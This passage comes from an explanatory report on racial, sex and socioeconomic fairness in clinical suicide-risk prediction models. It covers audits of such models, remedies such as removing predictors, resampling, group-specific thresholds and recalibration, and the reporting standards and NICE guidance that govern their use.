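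A model that cannot tell the groups apart would predict an average of 0.75% for each and treat them alike. But the auditor would compare that 0.75% with the recorded 0.5% in group B and conclude that the model overestimates the group's risk. Recalibrating the model separately for each group would then produce the unequal results in the table.

The missing attempts are unlikely to be a random half, since people who get no treatment after an attempt probably have sparse records as well. Suppose the model flagged 41% of the recorded attempts in group B but only 10% of the unrecorded ones. Measured sensitivity would be the same in both groups, so the model would pass an equal-opportunity test, although its true sensitivity in group B would be about 26%.

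### The audit of seven health systems

The best-known audit of suicide models by race is a 2021 study by Yates Coley and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They used 13.98 million mental health visits by about 1.4 million patients aged 13 or over at seven American health systems. Of these patients, 768 died by suicide within 90 days of a visit, and together they had made 3,143 visits in the 90 days before their deaths. The team trained a LASSO regression and a random forest on a random half of the patients and tested both on the other half.

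These models used social predictors, including race, ethnicity and insurance type, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021). The Hospitalist reports that the models also considered interactions between race and other variables. The table gives the number of visits followed by suicide in the full dataset and the AUCs in the test half.

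| Race or ethnicity on record | Visits followed by suicide | Per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| None recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

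At a 90th-percentile threshold, which flags the top 10% of visits, the regression's sensitivity was 62.2% for White patients, 27.5% for patients with no race on record and 10.0% for Black patients. The random forest did no better, at 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7% respectively, although Coley had expected it to be more accurate across groups.

The figures for Black patients are based on very few deaths. Sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% would match three and two flagged visits out of 30. Since there were about four visits for every death in the study, those 30 visits may come from only seven or eight people. The published confidence interval of 0% to 23% is about as wide as expected if every visit came from a different person, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

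Using a single threshold could explain much of the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients. The recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was about a fifth of the rate after White patients' visits. If the predictions were calibrated and followed bell curves, a threshold that gave 62% sensitivity in White patients would give only about 20% in Black patients, even with the same AUC in both groups. At the lower AUC that the study found, sensitivity in Black patients would be about 9%, close to the measured 10%. The model could therefore have matched the recorded risk of Black patients and still missed almost all of the deaths. If officials misclassify a larger share of Black suicides, that recorded risk is too low.

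The threshold cannot explain the result for patients with no race on record. Their suicide rate was the highest of any group, so under the same assumptions a calibrated model would have flagged about 80% of their visits before a suicide, but the actual figure was 27.5%. Sparse records are a plausible cause, because patients reported their race during clinic visits and those who seldom came had fewer chances to report it. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrusted health services or had too little access to them.

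Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists the researchers' possible explanations for the racial gaps: barriers to mental health care, less frequent diagnosis when patients get care, and suicides misclassified as accidents. Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, added that the sample may have been too small and that they could not tell which explanation was right. Coley advised health systems to audit every model and to pause before using one that performs poorly for some groups.

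### Better results for models of attempts

Unlike Coley's models, which predicted suicide deaths, the models used in Kaiser Permanente's clinics predict suicide attempts. The institute reports, without giving figures, that an audit of the model used in Washington state found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

In *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023) tested an existing model on 1.4 million mental health visits in Northern California, of which 9,093 were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports an overall AUC of 0.85, with little variation between groups.

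Sensitivity varied much more. At a false positive rate of 5%, it ranged from 28% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, who had the highest rate of attempts (19.3 per 1,000 visits), to 48% for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. At a false positive rate of 1%, it was lowest, at 7%, for patients whose race was "other" or unreported. The model therefore "performs well" across groups in ranking patients, but not in the flags it would produce at these thresholds.

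*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* found no consistent pattern by race alone at Mass General Brigham. Among general outpatients, AUC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency departments it was highest for Asian patients.

Models that predict suicide attempts may perform more evenly across groups than models that predict suicide deaths, because they are trained on far more cases. But audits of these models are less able to detect sparse health records. Official death records include people who had little health care, whereas an attempt is recorded only if a clinician saw the patient. People who avoid or cannot get care are therefore missing from the cases used to audit models of attempts.

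### The test in an American Indian population

The 2024 study at an Indian Health Service site in the south-western United States tested whether models built elsewhere would work in a population that their developers had barely included. The White Mountain Apache Tribe approved the project, and the tribe's surveillance system supplied the data on suicide deaths. After excluding contacts such as vaccinations, the researchers had about 331,600 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native.

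Researchers compared the Mental Health Research Network's primary care models with an earlier Vanderbilt University model and with the site's existing screening. They counted that screening as positive if a patient had a recent positive questionnaire, a recent record of suicidal thoughts or any earlier recorded attempt.

| Measure | Network models | Vanderbilt model | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
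| AUC, attempt within 90 days | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AUC, death within 90 days | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Share of visits before an attempt in the top 10% of scores | 51% | 20% | – |

The network's AUC of 0.86 for deaths is much higher than the 0.60 that Coley and colleagues found for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Both figures are based on few deaths, but the newer one's interval, 0.78 to 0.92, lies entirely above the earlier estimate. The researchers also cite a study of Alaska Native patients in which the network's models were highly accurate.

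The Vanderbilt model may have done worse because it relied more on counts of visits and billing codes, which depend on how a health system works as well as on how ill its patients are. Body mass index was the third most important predictor in the original data but 810th at the new site.

Neither model's predicted risks were accurate at first. The researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which adjusts them to match observed rates while keeping patients in essentially the same order of risk. The correction relies on recorded attempts, so any under-recording would make the corrected risks too low.

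The network's model was also no more precise than screening at the same sensitivity. When each identified about 37% of the visits before an attempt, staff would have had to assess 50 visits flagged by the model to find one that preceded an attempt, compared with 39 flagged by screening, although the confidence intervals overlap. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find more people, but reaching 70% sensitivity would mean assessing 123 visits for each one followed by an attempt. Screening identified none of the visits before a suicide.

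## Removing, keeping or correcting a predictor

A developer who finds that a suicide-risk model performs badly for one group can remove a predictor, train the model differently, adjust its scores or thresholds, or collect better data. Most of these remedies shift errors from one group to another without reducing the total.

### Deleting the predictor

Suppose that 100,000 men and 100,000 women have identical health records apart from their sex, and that 0.3% of the men and 0.1% of the women will die by suicide. A model that includes sex can predict both risks correctly. A model without it has the same inputs for every patient, so it predicts 0.2% for all of them, which is two-thirds of the men's actual risk and twice the women's.

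| Threshold | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Flags all the men (300 of the 400 deaths) | Flags nobody |
| 0.15% | Flags all the men (300 of the 400 deaths) | Flags everybody (all 400 deaths) |

At a threshold of 0.25%, removing sex from the model means missing 300 people who will die and whom it would otherwise have flagged. At 0.15%, removing sex adds the 100 women who will die, but it does so by flagging 100,000 women whose true risk is below the health system's threshold for offering help. In both cases, removing sex reduces net benefit by the equivalent of about 50 true positives.

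Yet the model without sex satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds exactly at both thresholds, because it flags either nobody or everybody. It also passes an overall calibration check, because its average predicted risk matches the 0.2% of patients who die.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives another example of errors that an overall check misses. A model assigns 50 men and 50 women predicted risks of 80% or 20%, and both figures are right on average. But the men given 80% have a true risk of 40%, and the women given 20% have a true risk of 60%. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, using the model is worse for men than treating none of them and worse for women than treating them all.

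How much each group's predictions change depends on its share of the data. If 90% of the patients in the first example were men, roughly as at the VA, the model without sex would predict 0.28% for everyone. Men's predicted risk would hardly change, while women's would almost triple. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* describes the same pattern in lung cancer screening, where removing race from models built mostly on data from White people leaves White patients' eligibility unchanged and worsens calibration for minorities. It also cites a lung cancer model in which removing race made fewer of the African Americans who developed the disease eligible for screening, and more of the Hispanic Americans who developed it.

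Deleting a predictor from a finished model is different from retraining without it. If the software sets "male" to zero, every patient is scored as a woman, which in the first example means a risk of 0.1%. This understates men's risk by two thirds, compared with one third after retraining.

### When deletion helps

Deleting a predictor can be the better choice when its weight reflects how clinicians record the outcome. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) tested five ways to correct a model of postpartum depression that used race. Two deleted race, one by setting it to zero and one by retraining the model without it. The other three weighted patients in training by race and outcome, and one of those also removed race. Deletion gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness. An earlier study of postpartum depression, which the paper cites, found reweighting more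 effective, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

The hospital's reviewers had another reason to drop race. The software would show clinicians the main predictors behind each flag, and the reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race or act on it.

Liu and colleagues also suspected that their data recorded treatment more than illness, because postpartum depression was recorded for 9.8% of patients in 2019, compared with about 14% in the research literature. If clinicians diagnose it less often in one racial group, the model will learn a lower risk for that group, and removing race from the model will partly correct this. In the earlier example of under-recorded suicide attempts, a model that could not tell the groups apart had the same advantage.

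The case for deleting race from a model of suicide deaths is therefore stronger than the case for deleting sex. Misclassified deaths may explain part of the recorded difference in suicide rates between races, but they are very unlikely to explain why the rate is four times as high in men as in women. Consistent with this, REACH VET 2.0 dropped race and probably kept sex.

### Reconstructing a deleted attribute

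Deleting a field does not remove the information if other fields carry it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a person's gender can be revealed by a single feature, such as a name on a CV, or by a combination of features, such as a browsing history. Prescriptions, diagnoses and occupation in a health record can do the same. A model can use this information without identifying anyone's sex, by giving weight to facts that are more common in one sex.

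Suppose 20% of the women in the first example have a prescription for contraception, and 10% of the men and 1% of the women work in construction. Nobody is in both groups, and neither fact helps to predict risk once sex is known. A model that leaves out sex would still use both facts.

| Fact in the record | Men | Women | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive prescription | 0 | 20,000 | 0.10% |
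| Works in construction | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.28% |
| Neither | 90,000 | 79,000 | 0.21% |

At a threshold of 0.25%, the model now flags the construction workers, who include about 31 of the people who will die, compared with 300 for the model that uses sex. Its estimate is almost three times the true risk for a woman in construction and about two thirds of the true risk for a man in an office. If the model used hundreds of facts like occupation, its predictions would come closer to 0.3% for most men and 0.1% for most women, and the largest errors would be for people whose records are unusual for their sex.

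When a model can reconstruct a deleted predictor from the remaining ones, it also becomes harder to examine. Critics of the original REACH VET could see exactly how much weight it gave to being male. If the VA had deleted sex, some of that weight would have spread across dozens of other predictors, where nobody could have seen it directly.

Removing a sensitive attribute can leave disparities in place when other predictors are correlated with it. *KAISEN* (2026) audited three types of clinical risk model that excluded 15 sensitive attributes. It still found disparities, which it attributes to correlated features. For socioeconomic groups, none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a gap as large as the real one. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) measured how well a model ranks patients of one sex against patients of the other. Deleting sex reduced the disparity when sex was unrelated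 to the other predictors. Once the researchers introduced a correlation, the model without sex had the largest disparity of those compared.

Adding or removing an attribute sometimes makes little or no difference to a model's performance. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* found that adding race and ethnicity left the AUC at 0.74 and did not improve calibration. Either the other predictors already contained the predictive information in race and ethnicity, or race and ethnicity contained little. Al Noman and colleagues likewise found that suppressing sensitive attributes in their intensive-care model changed its errors much less than reweighting did.

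A developer could also delete the proxies. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) names geographic location as one feature that can encode a removed attribute, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxies. Removing postcode might not make the predictions much worse. An alcohol-related diagnosis can also act as a proxy for sex because it is more common in men, but removing it would give clinicians a worse estimate of risk for both sexes.

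A developer also can't safely use a proxy to check fairness when the attribute itself is missing. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a model is fair with respect to a proxy but unfair with respect to the real attribute. For instance, equal error rates in deprived and affluent areas don't guarantee equal error rates for poor and better-off patients.

### Separate models and rebalanced data

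Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022), in *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, changed the training data instead of the predictors. They used 35.4 million records of Californian emergency department visits from 2009 to 2012. The models used a single visit to predict whether the patient would die by suicide by the end of 2013, as happened for about one record in 940.

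With an outcome this rare, a model can be 99.9% accurate by predicting that nobody will die. Developers often avoid this by training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases. The researchers compared three ways of doing so. "Blind" resampling ignored race when balancing the two outcomes but left it in the record. "Separate" resampling balanced the outcomes within each racial group and trained a separate model for each group. "Equity" resampling drew 7,500 records of each outcome from each of four groups and trained one model on all 60,000.

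The table shows the gap in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Blind | Separate | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 | 16 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 37 | 13 | 12 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| Random forest | 58 | 20 | 13 |

Both alternatives cut the gap by more than half, but they also moved the false alarms. These are the results for logistic regression.

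| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, blind | 43% | 30% | 32% | 76% |
| Sensitivity, separate | 69% | 56% | 63% | 58% |
| Sensitivity, equity | 58% | 52% | 63% | 61% |
| False positive rate, blind | 9% | 7% | 6% | 43% |
| False positive rate, separate | 34% | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| False positive rate, equity | 21% | 22% | 24% | 29% |

Applying these rates to the whole dataset gives a rough estimate of the effect of switching from blind to equity resampling. The number of correctly flagged records would rise from about 2,700 to 4,800 among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and fall from about 21,300 to 17,100 among White patients, a net loss of about 2,100. False alarms would rise from 1.1 million to 3.8 million in the three minority groups and fall from 7.4 million to 5.0 million among White patients. Reeves and colleagues prioritized sensitivity because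 they assumed the follow-up would be a phone call, and the trade-off is defensible on that assumption.

Neither equity resampling nor separate models improved the ability to identify who was at risk within a group. For Black patients, the regression's AUC was 0.73 with blind resampling, 0.71 with equity resampling and 0.66 with a separate model. The two alternatives did change how many people in each group scored above the threshold. In the original data, suicide followed 161 of every 100,000 records for White patients and 47 for Black patients. Equity resampling sets both rates to 50%, so the model no longer learns that difference. A developer could get much the same result by keeping the blind model and giving each group its own threshold.

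Resampling also cannot add new cases. The training data held only about 1,260 records of Black patients who died by suicide, so each appeared about six times in the equity sample. The researchers left out Native American patients, who had the highest suicide rate, because there were too few deaths in that group.

Fitting a separate model for each group can also make predictions less accurate. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, both separate models and race interaction terms lowered AUC in every racial group, with the largest drops in minority groups. Simply adding race as a predictor gave the smallest gap between groups, but partly because AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients, the group with the highest AUC.

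The small gain from refitting REACH VET for veterans in legal trouble may be overstated, because Meerwijk and colleagues tested each model on the data they had used to fit it. This usually inflates measured performance more for a model fitted to about 176 cases a month than for one fitted to 2,710.

Separate models also face an objection of principle. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* argues that categories such as race are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive, and that modelling them separately can encourage the false belief that differences in outcome are biological.

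### Sharing information between groups

A model can instead let groups differ only where the data give good reason. Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, developed a method of this kind called FAIR-PLR. For a patient in group k with predictors x,

log-odds of the outcome = x · (β₀ + βₖ)

Here β₀ is the set of weights for the largest group, and βₖ is the set of adjustments for group k. A penalty increases with the size of every weight and adjustment. An adjustment therefore stays at or near zero unless it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, and a small group mostly uses the largest group's weights. For example, two groups share the same weight for depression if it predicts suicidal behaviour about equally well in both, while a group in which alcohol matters much more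 gets its own adjustment for alcohol.

The method also gives each group equal total weight in training, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the fit. The data contain 17 times as many people with private insurance as people on Medicare, so before adjustment for the survey's sampling, each privately insured person would get about one seventeenth the weight of a person on Medicare.

Afrose and colleagues tested the method on 452,344 adults who answered an American government survey between 2013 and 2023. The outcome was having thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year, which 6.4% reported. The table gives the best-served group's result divided by the worst-served group's, so 1 means no gap. Sensitivity is for the top 5% of predicted risk. The single model has no group-specific adjustments.

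| Groups compared | Measure | FAIR-PLR | Single model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Sex | Sensitivity | 1.10 | 1.06 | 2.22 |
| Race | AUC | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| Race | Sensitivity | 1.60 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Insurance | AUC | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| Insurance | Sensitivity | 1.41 | 1.83 | 3.44 |

FAIR-PLR considerably narrowed the gaps in sensitivity by race and insurance, but not the gap by sex, which was already small. It did not improve overall accuracy. According to the abstract, it matches or improves on every baseline, but ordinary logistic regression had the same AUC (0.885) when the groups were defined by age or insurance type, and a slightly higher one when they were defined by race (0.885 against 0.881).

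The separate models look like a poor benchmark, so the comparison with the single model is more informative. FAIR-PLR's AUC for Hispanic respondents was 0.33 higher than the separate model's, which implies that the separate model did little better than guessing, even though the data included more than 76,000 Hispanic adults. Of these, 4,578 reported the outcome, which should be plenty for a regression with 33 predictors.

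The results may not apply to hospital models. Most people who report suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide, and the survey measured distress and suicidal thoughts over the same year, so the model did not predict future outcomes. The survey also excludes prisoners and homeless people outside shelters, two groups at high risk. One of the researchers, Alina Peluso, led the paper on REACH VET 2.0, but FAIR-PLR has not yet been tested on health records.

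### Group-specific thresholds

Using separate thresholds changes only whom staff contact, not the model. In the earlier example, thresholds of 1.4% for men and 0.5% for women equalised sensitivity but reduced the number of people found by 13 and made PPV unequal.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that such thresholds cannot minimise the harm from errors if the scores are calibrated in each group and the errors cost the same in each. Flagging a patient with risk r is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss, r × M, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − r) × F. This happens when

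r > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The formula doesn't depend on the patient's group, so the best threshold is the same for everyone.

The proof also shows when different thresholds are justified. A group needs a higher threshold if F is larger for its members, as it may be where a flag is more likely to end in a police visit. A group whose attempts go unrecorded may need a lower one, because its scores may be too low. If clinicians record only half of that group's attempts, a predicted risk of 1.5% means a true risk of 3%, so a 1.5% threshold for its members gives them the same chance of help as a 3% threshold gives everyone else. However, it is hard to know what share of attempts is recorded.

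Separate thresholds for each racial group did not reliably help in Coley and colleagues' audit of seven health systems. They raised sensitivity in some groups and lowered it in others, according to NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color*. Sensitivity would be expected to fall in a high-scoring group if the threshold flags only the top few percent of each group. According to the same summary, lower thresholds could expose low-risk people to unnecessary and intrusive interventions. Staff would also need a rule for patients with no race on record.

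Separate thresholds for men and women also raise a legal problem. If the threshold is 1.4% for men and 0.5% for women, a woman with a predicted risk of 1% gets a call and a man with the same risk does not, only because of his sex. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule has unequal results. A hospital that adopts separate thresholds to avoid disparate impact may face a complaint of disparate treatment. Using sex to estimate risk is easier to defend on clinical grounds, because it makes the estimate more accurate.

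### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates. Applying the same correction to everyone fixes the average but can widen calibration gaps between groups. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a uniform correction called Platt scaling improved overall calibration but widened the relative differences in calibration error by sex and by residential instability. A relative difference is a ratio, so it can worsen even when both groups improve. If two groups' errors fall from 4 and 5 points to 1 and 2, the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

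Recalibrating each group separately corrects the average error in each. In the example with 50 men and 50 women, the corrected risks would be 40% and 10% for men and 90% and 60% for women. At a threshold of 50%, the model would flag every woman and no men. Given the information in the model, this is the best decision for both sexes, but it violates equalised odds as much as any rule could, because the true and false positive rates are both 100% for women and 0% for men.

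Recalibrating by group also undoes the removal of a predictor. If a developer removes sex from the model in the first example and then recalibrates separately for men and women, the predictions return to 0.3% for men and 0.1% for women. A health system that wants calibrated scores for both sexes has to use sex somewhere, unless the other predictors fully account for the difference in risk.

Correcting predictions separately for men and women requires enough cases to fit each correction. The 37 suicide deaths in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* would be too few to do this with any confidence.

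### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a large group has more influence than a small one. Worst-group training, also called distributionally robust optimisation, repeatedly measures the error in each group and gives more weight to the group with the highest error.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested worst-group training against ordinary training, separate models for each group and balanced sampling. The models predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions using three American databases, the largest covering 212,140 Stanford patients. With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training on all the data. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in one model of hospital deaths, but worst-group training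 by age made that model less accurate, especially for younger patients.

One reason is that the group with the largest error is often the one with the most events. In the first example, a model that gave each sex its correct average risk would still have a training error (cross-entropy) about 2.6 times as high for men as for women. Worst-group training would concentrate on men even if the model ranked risk among women badly. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the error due to the base rate. This reduced performance least in the age comparison, but did not generally beat ordinary training either.

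But the outcomes they studied were far more common than suicide. They acknowledge that these methods might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or extreme imbalance between groups, and suicide prediction often involves all three.

### Asking about the problem directly

Replacing a proxy with a direct question adds information, which the other remedies cannot do. In the earlier housing example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had unstable housing and a 6% risk of a suicide attempt, while the rest had a 1.6% risk. Suppose staff ask everyone about housing, 70% of those with unstable housing say so, and 3% of the others wrongly appear to have unstable housing.

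| | Address change | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 3,390 | 970 |
| Their average risk | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Average risk of everyone else | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable patients whose scores rise wrongly | 2,610 | 270 |
| Unstable patients whose scores do not rise | 220 | 300 |

The housing question cuts the number of wrongly raised scores by about nine tenths, but it misses slightly more people with unstable housing than the address data did. A health system might therefore keep both predictors. It should also record "not asked" separately from "no", because otherwise patients who seldom see a clinician will appear to have secure homes.

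The same problem is worse for questions about money and violence, because people may have reasons not to answer truthfully. For example, military sexual trauma is under-reported to the VA.

A direct measure can also fail because it is poorly recorded. On clinicians' advice, Meerwijk and colleagues added family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide-risk interview and past attempts that caused injury to their model for veterans in legal trouble. PPV went from 12.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within chance variation. They counted family discord only if someone had entered a diagnosis code for it in the previous month, which probably missed most of it. They suggest trying other definitions.

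### Better data or constraints now

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may require more patients from that group or more informative predictors. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* argues for acting during training, because ordinary training suppresses signals specific to minorities. It holds that constraints such as equal opportunity can narrow the differences in missed cases, provided that developers document the trade-offs and justify them clinically. Afrose and colleagues also want performance in each group to be a goal of training instead of a check by auditors afterwards.

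The right view depends on why the model misses people. If it ranks a group's patients well but few of them reach the threshold, a constraint or a lower threshold can find more of them immediately, but it also produces more false alarms. This was probably most of the problem for Black patients in the seven-system audit. If the model ranks a group's patients badly, as it did for American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the same audit, a lower threshold mostly adds people who are not at risk, and only better data will help the group.

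At the rate found in that audit, the seven health systems would need about 40 years to record 300 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide. Pooling records from more systems would be quicker. Until better data are available, a lower threshold for an under-flagged group is much easier to justify where a flag leads to a phone call than where it may bring the police.

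## What reporting standards, guidelines and law require

None of the main rules on suicide-risk models limits how much a model's errors may differ between groups. Reporting standards recommend that developers publish these differences. Clinical guidance in England advises against predicting suicide in people who have self-harmed. Discrimination law restricts the use of some predictors, such as sex, but mostly does not cover others, such as income and postcode.

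### What developers should report

The main reporting standard is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a medical prediction model. It replaced a 2015 version that put less emphasis on fairness. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) defines a fair model as one that does not discriminate against people because of attributes such as age, race, sex or socioeconomic status. This definition covers poverty, which most discrimination law leaves out.

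Several items deal with differences between groups. The table pairs them with problems described earlier.

| What authors should report | What it could reveal about a suicide-risk model |
|---|---|
| How well the data represent the intended patients | Whether uninsured people are missing |
| Whether data preparation was similar across groups | Whether a blank field counts as "no" for patients who seldom see a doctor |
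| Whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across groups | Whether officials record more of one group's suicides as accidents |
| Any methods used to make the model fairer, and why | Whether the developer removed sex or rebalanced the data |
| Any recalibration for particular groups | Whether the developer corrected men's and women's risks separately |
| Performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals | Whether the model misses more men than women |

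A paper can follow the checklist and still describe an unfair model, because the checklist covers what authors report and not how they build the model. Authors also choose the subgroups and the measures. They could report only AUC for each sex, which can hide large differences in sensitivity. If authors do not know whether, say, outcome recording differed between groups, Collins and colleagues ask them only to say so, which would still help a hospital by showing that nobody had checked.

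Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only 11 of 91 suicide research articles mentioned following TRIPOD, the earlier version of the guideline, although 79% of the 91 appeared after it was first published. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for checking how fully papers meet the new version's reporting recommendations.

### How reviewers appraise a model

A companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), helps reviewers judge whether a model is well made and whether its published results are reliable. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", then rate their concern in each area as low, high or unclear.

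In this tool, a high "risk of bias" means that the published performance figures may be systematically wrong, not that the model treats a group unfairly. A careful study could show that a model misses twice as many women as men and still be rated at low risk of bias.

Moons and colleagues use a separate term, algorithmic bias, for predictions that benefit or disadvantage certain groups without justification. They cover it in the general questions, and none of the 34 questions is only about performance in subgroups. One question is whether researchers defined and assessed the outcome in a similar way for all participants, which is directly relevant to label bias. Another is whether they kept training data out of the test data. The UMass Memorial study would probably fail that question because it split its data by visit rather than by patient.

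Reviewers also rate applicability, which is how well a study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. They could have high concern about even a well-tested model of suicide attempts if a hospital wanted to use it to prevent deaths. They could also have high concern about a model built on insured patients if a clinic for uninsured people wanted to use it.

### What the review of 167 models found

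Seyedsalehi and colleagues used the previous version of PROBAST to appraise 167 models and 29 external validations, which test an existing model on new patients.

| | Newly developed models | External validations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 167 | 29 |
| High risk of bias | 167 (100%) | 27 (93%) |
| Calibration assessed | 15 (9%) | 9 (31%) |
| Based on American data | 99 (59%) | 26 (90%) |

Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models (8%) on new patients. The most common faults across models and validations were incomplete or incorrect evaluation of performance (92%), too few people with the outcome (77%) and poor handling of missing data (66%). Developers rebalanced the data for 41 models, which inflates predicted risks. They recalibrated only one of those models afterwards, so a hospital could not sensibly apply a threshold such as "3% risk" to the other 40.

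A model at high risk of bias can still predict well. The review identified five models that ranked patients well and had adequate calibration in new data. One was OxMIS, the Oxford calculator for people with severe mental illness, and the other four were the Mental Health Research Network's models. Two of the reviewers declared that they had helped develop OxMIS. The review considered calibration adequate even though the network's models of suicide death overestimated risk by a factor of two to four in the highest-scoring 0.5%.

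The review says little about fairness. Its main results compare performance by outcome, data source and number of predictors, but not by patients' sex, ethnicity or deprivation. The closest evidence on fairness is the test in an American Indian population. That study was the only one the reviewers found that compared competing models on the same data.

Many of the original datasets were too small for subgroup comparisons. The median development study had 137 people with the outcome. If a tenth of them belonged to one ethnic group, that group would have about 14 cases. A model that flagged six of those would have a sensitivity of 43%, with a confidence interval of 21% to 67%. The median external validation had 806 people with the outcome, so the same group would have about 80 cases and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

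### England's advice against prediction

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes clinical guidance for England, tells staff in *Self-harm* (2022) not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or can be discharged. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Staff should instead ask about the person's needs, circumstances and safety, and mental health professionals should combine the answers into an individual account called a risk formulation. In May 2026 NICE still listed the guideline with its September 2022 publication date.

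NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. Members feared that services would use a low score to withhold care even when the score was wrong. They knew of treatments that services offered to people who self-harmed only if they were rated "high" risk. They also thought that a fixed label could lead staff to miss new dangers. Unequal sensitivity between groups would make the first problem worse, because a service that rationed care by score would turn away a larger share of at-risk patients from the group the model missed most often.

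The evidence behind the advice was thin. The review question included machine learning, but the reviewers found only two studies, and neither met the review's criteria. Both compared assessments by different kinds of staff rather than comparing a tool with ordinary care. The committee therefore relied mostly on its own experience. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises separate research on short risk scales, most of which did no better than ratings by clinicians or patients themselves. Those results do not establish how well a model based on the full health record would do.

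Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, reply that NICE ignored a large body of research on how well models predict. Fazel co-developed OxMIS. They accept that denial of care is a valid concern, but point out that clinicians can also deny care without a tool, and that nobody has shown whether using one leads to more denials. They find it "problematic" that the committee saw no need to recommend research on the question. By contrast, the 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense makes prediction models a research priority, while warning that they could worsen existing biases.

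Seyedsalehi and Fazel also object to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), which extends NICE's advice from people who have self-harmed to mental health patients generally. NHS England says that a "tick-box culture" of unvalidated forms has developed in some areas. They reply that NHS England widened the advice without a new evidence review.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel disagree with NICE less than it appears, because they also oppose using models before researchers have measured their effects on care. NICE's concern applies most clearly to a hospital that discharges people because of low scores. It applies much less to a programme that phones people with high scores and leaves everyone else's care unchanged. But the guideline makes no exception for outreach, so an English service that used a model to choose which self-harm patients to phone would go against it. NICE guidelines are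 not mandatory. A randomised trial in three large American health systems is now testing whether using a model reduces suicide attempts.

### The American rule on decision support tools

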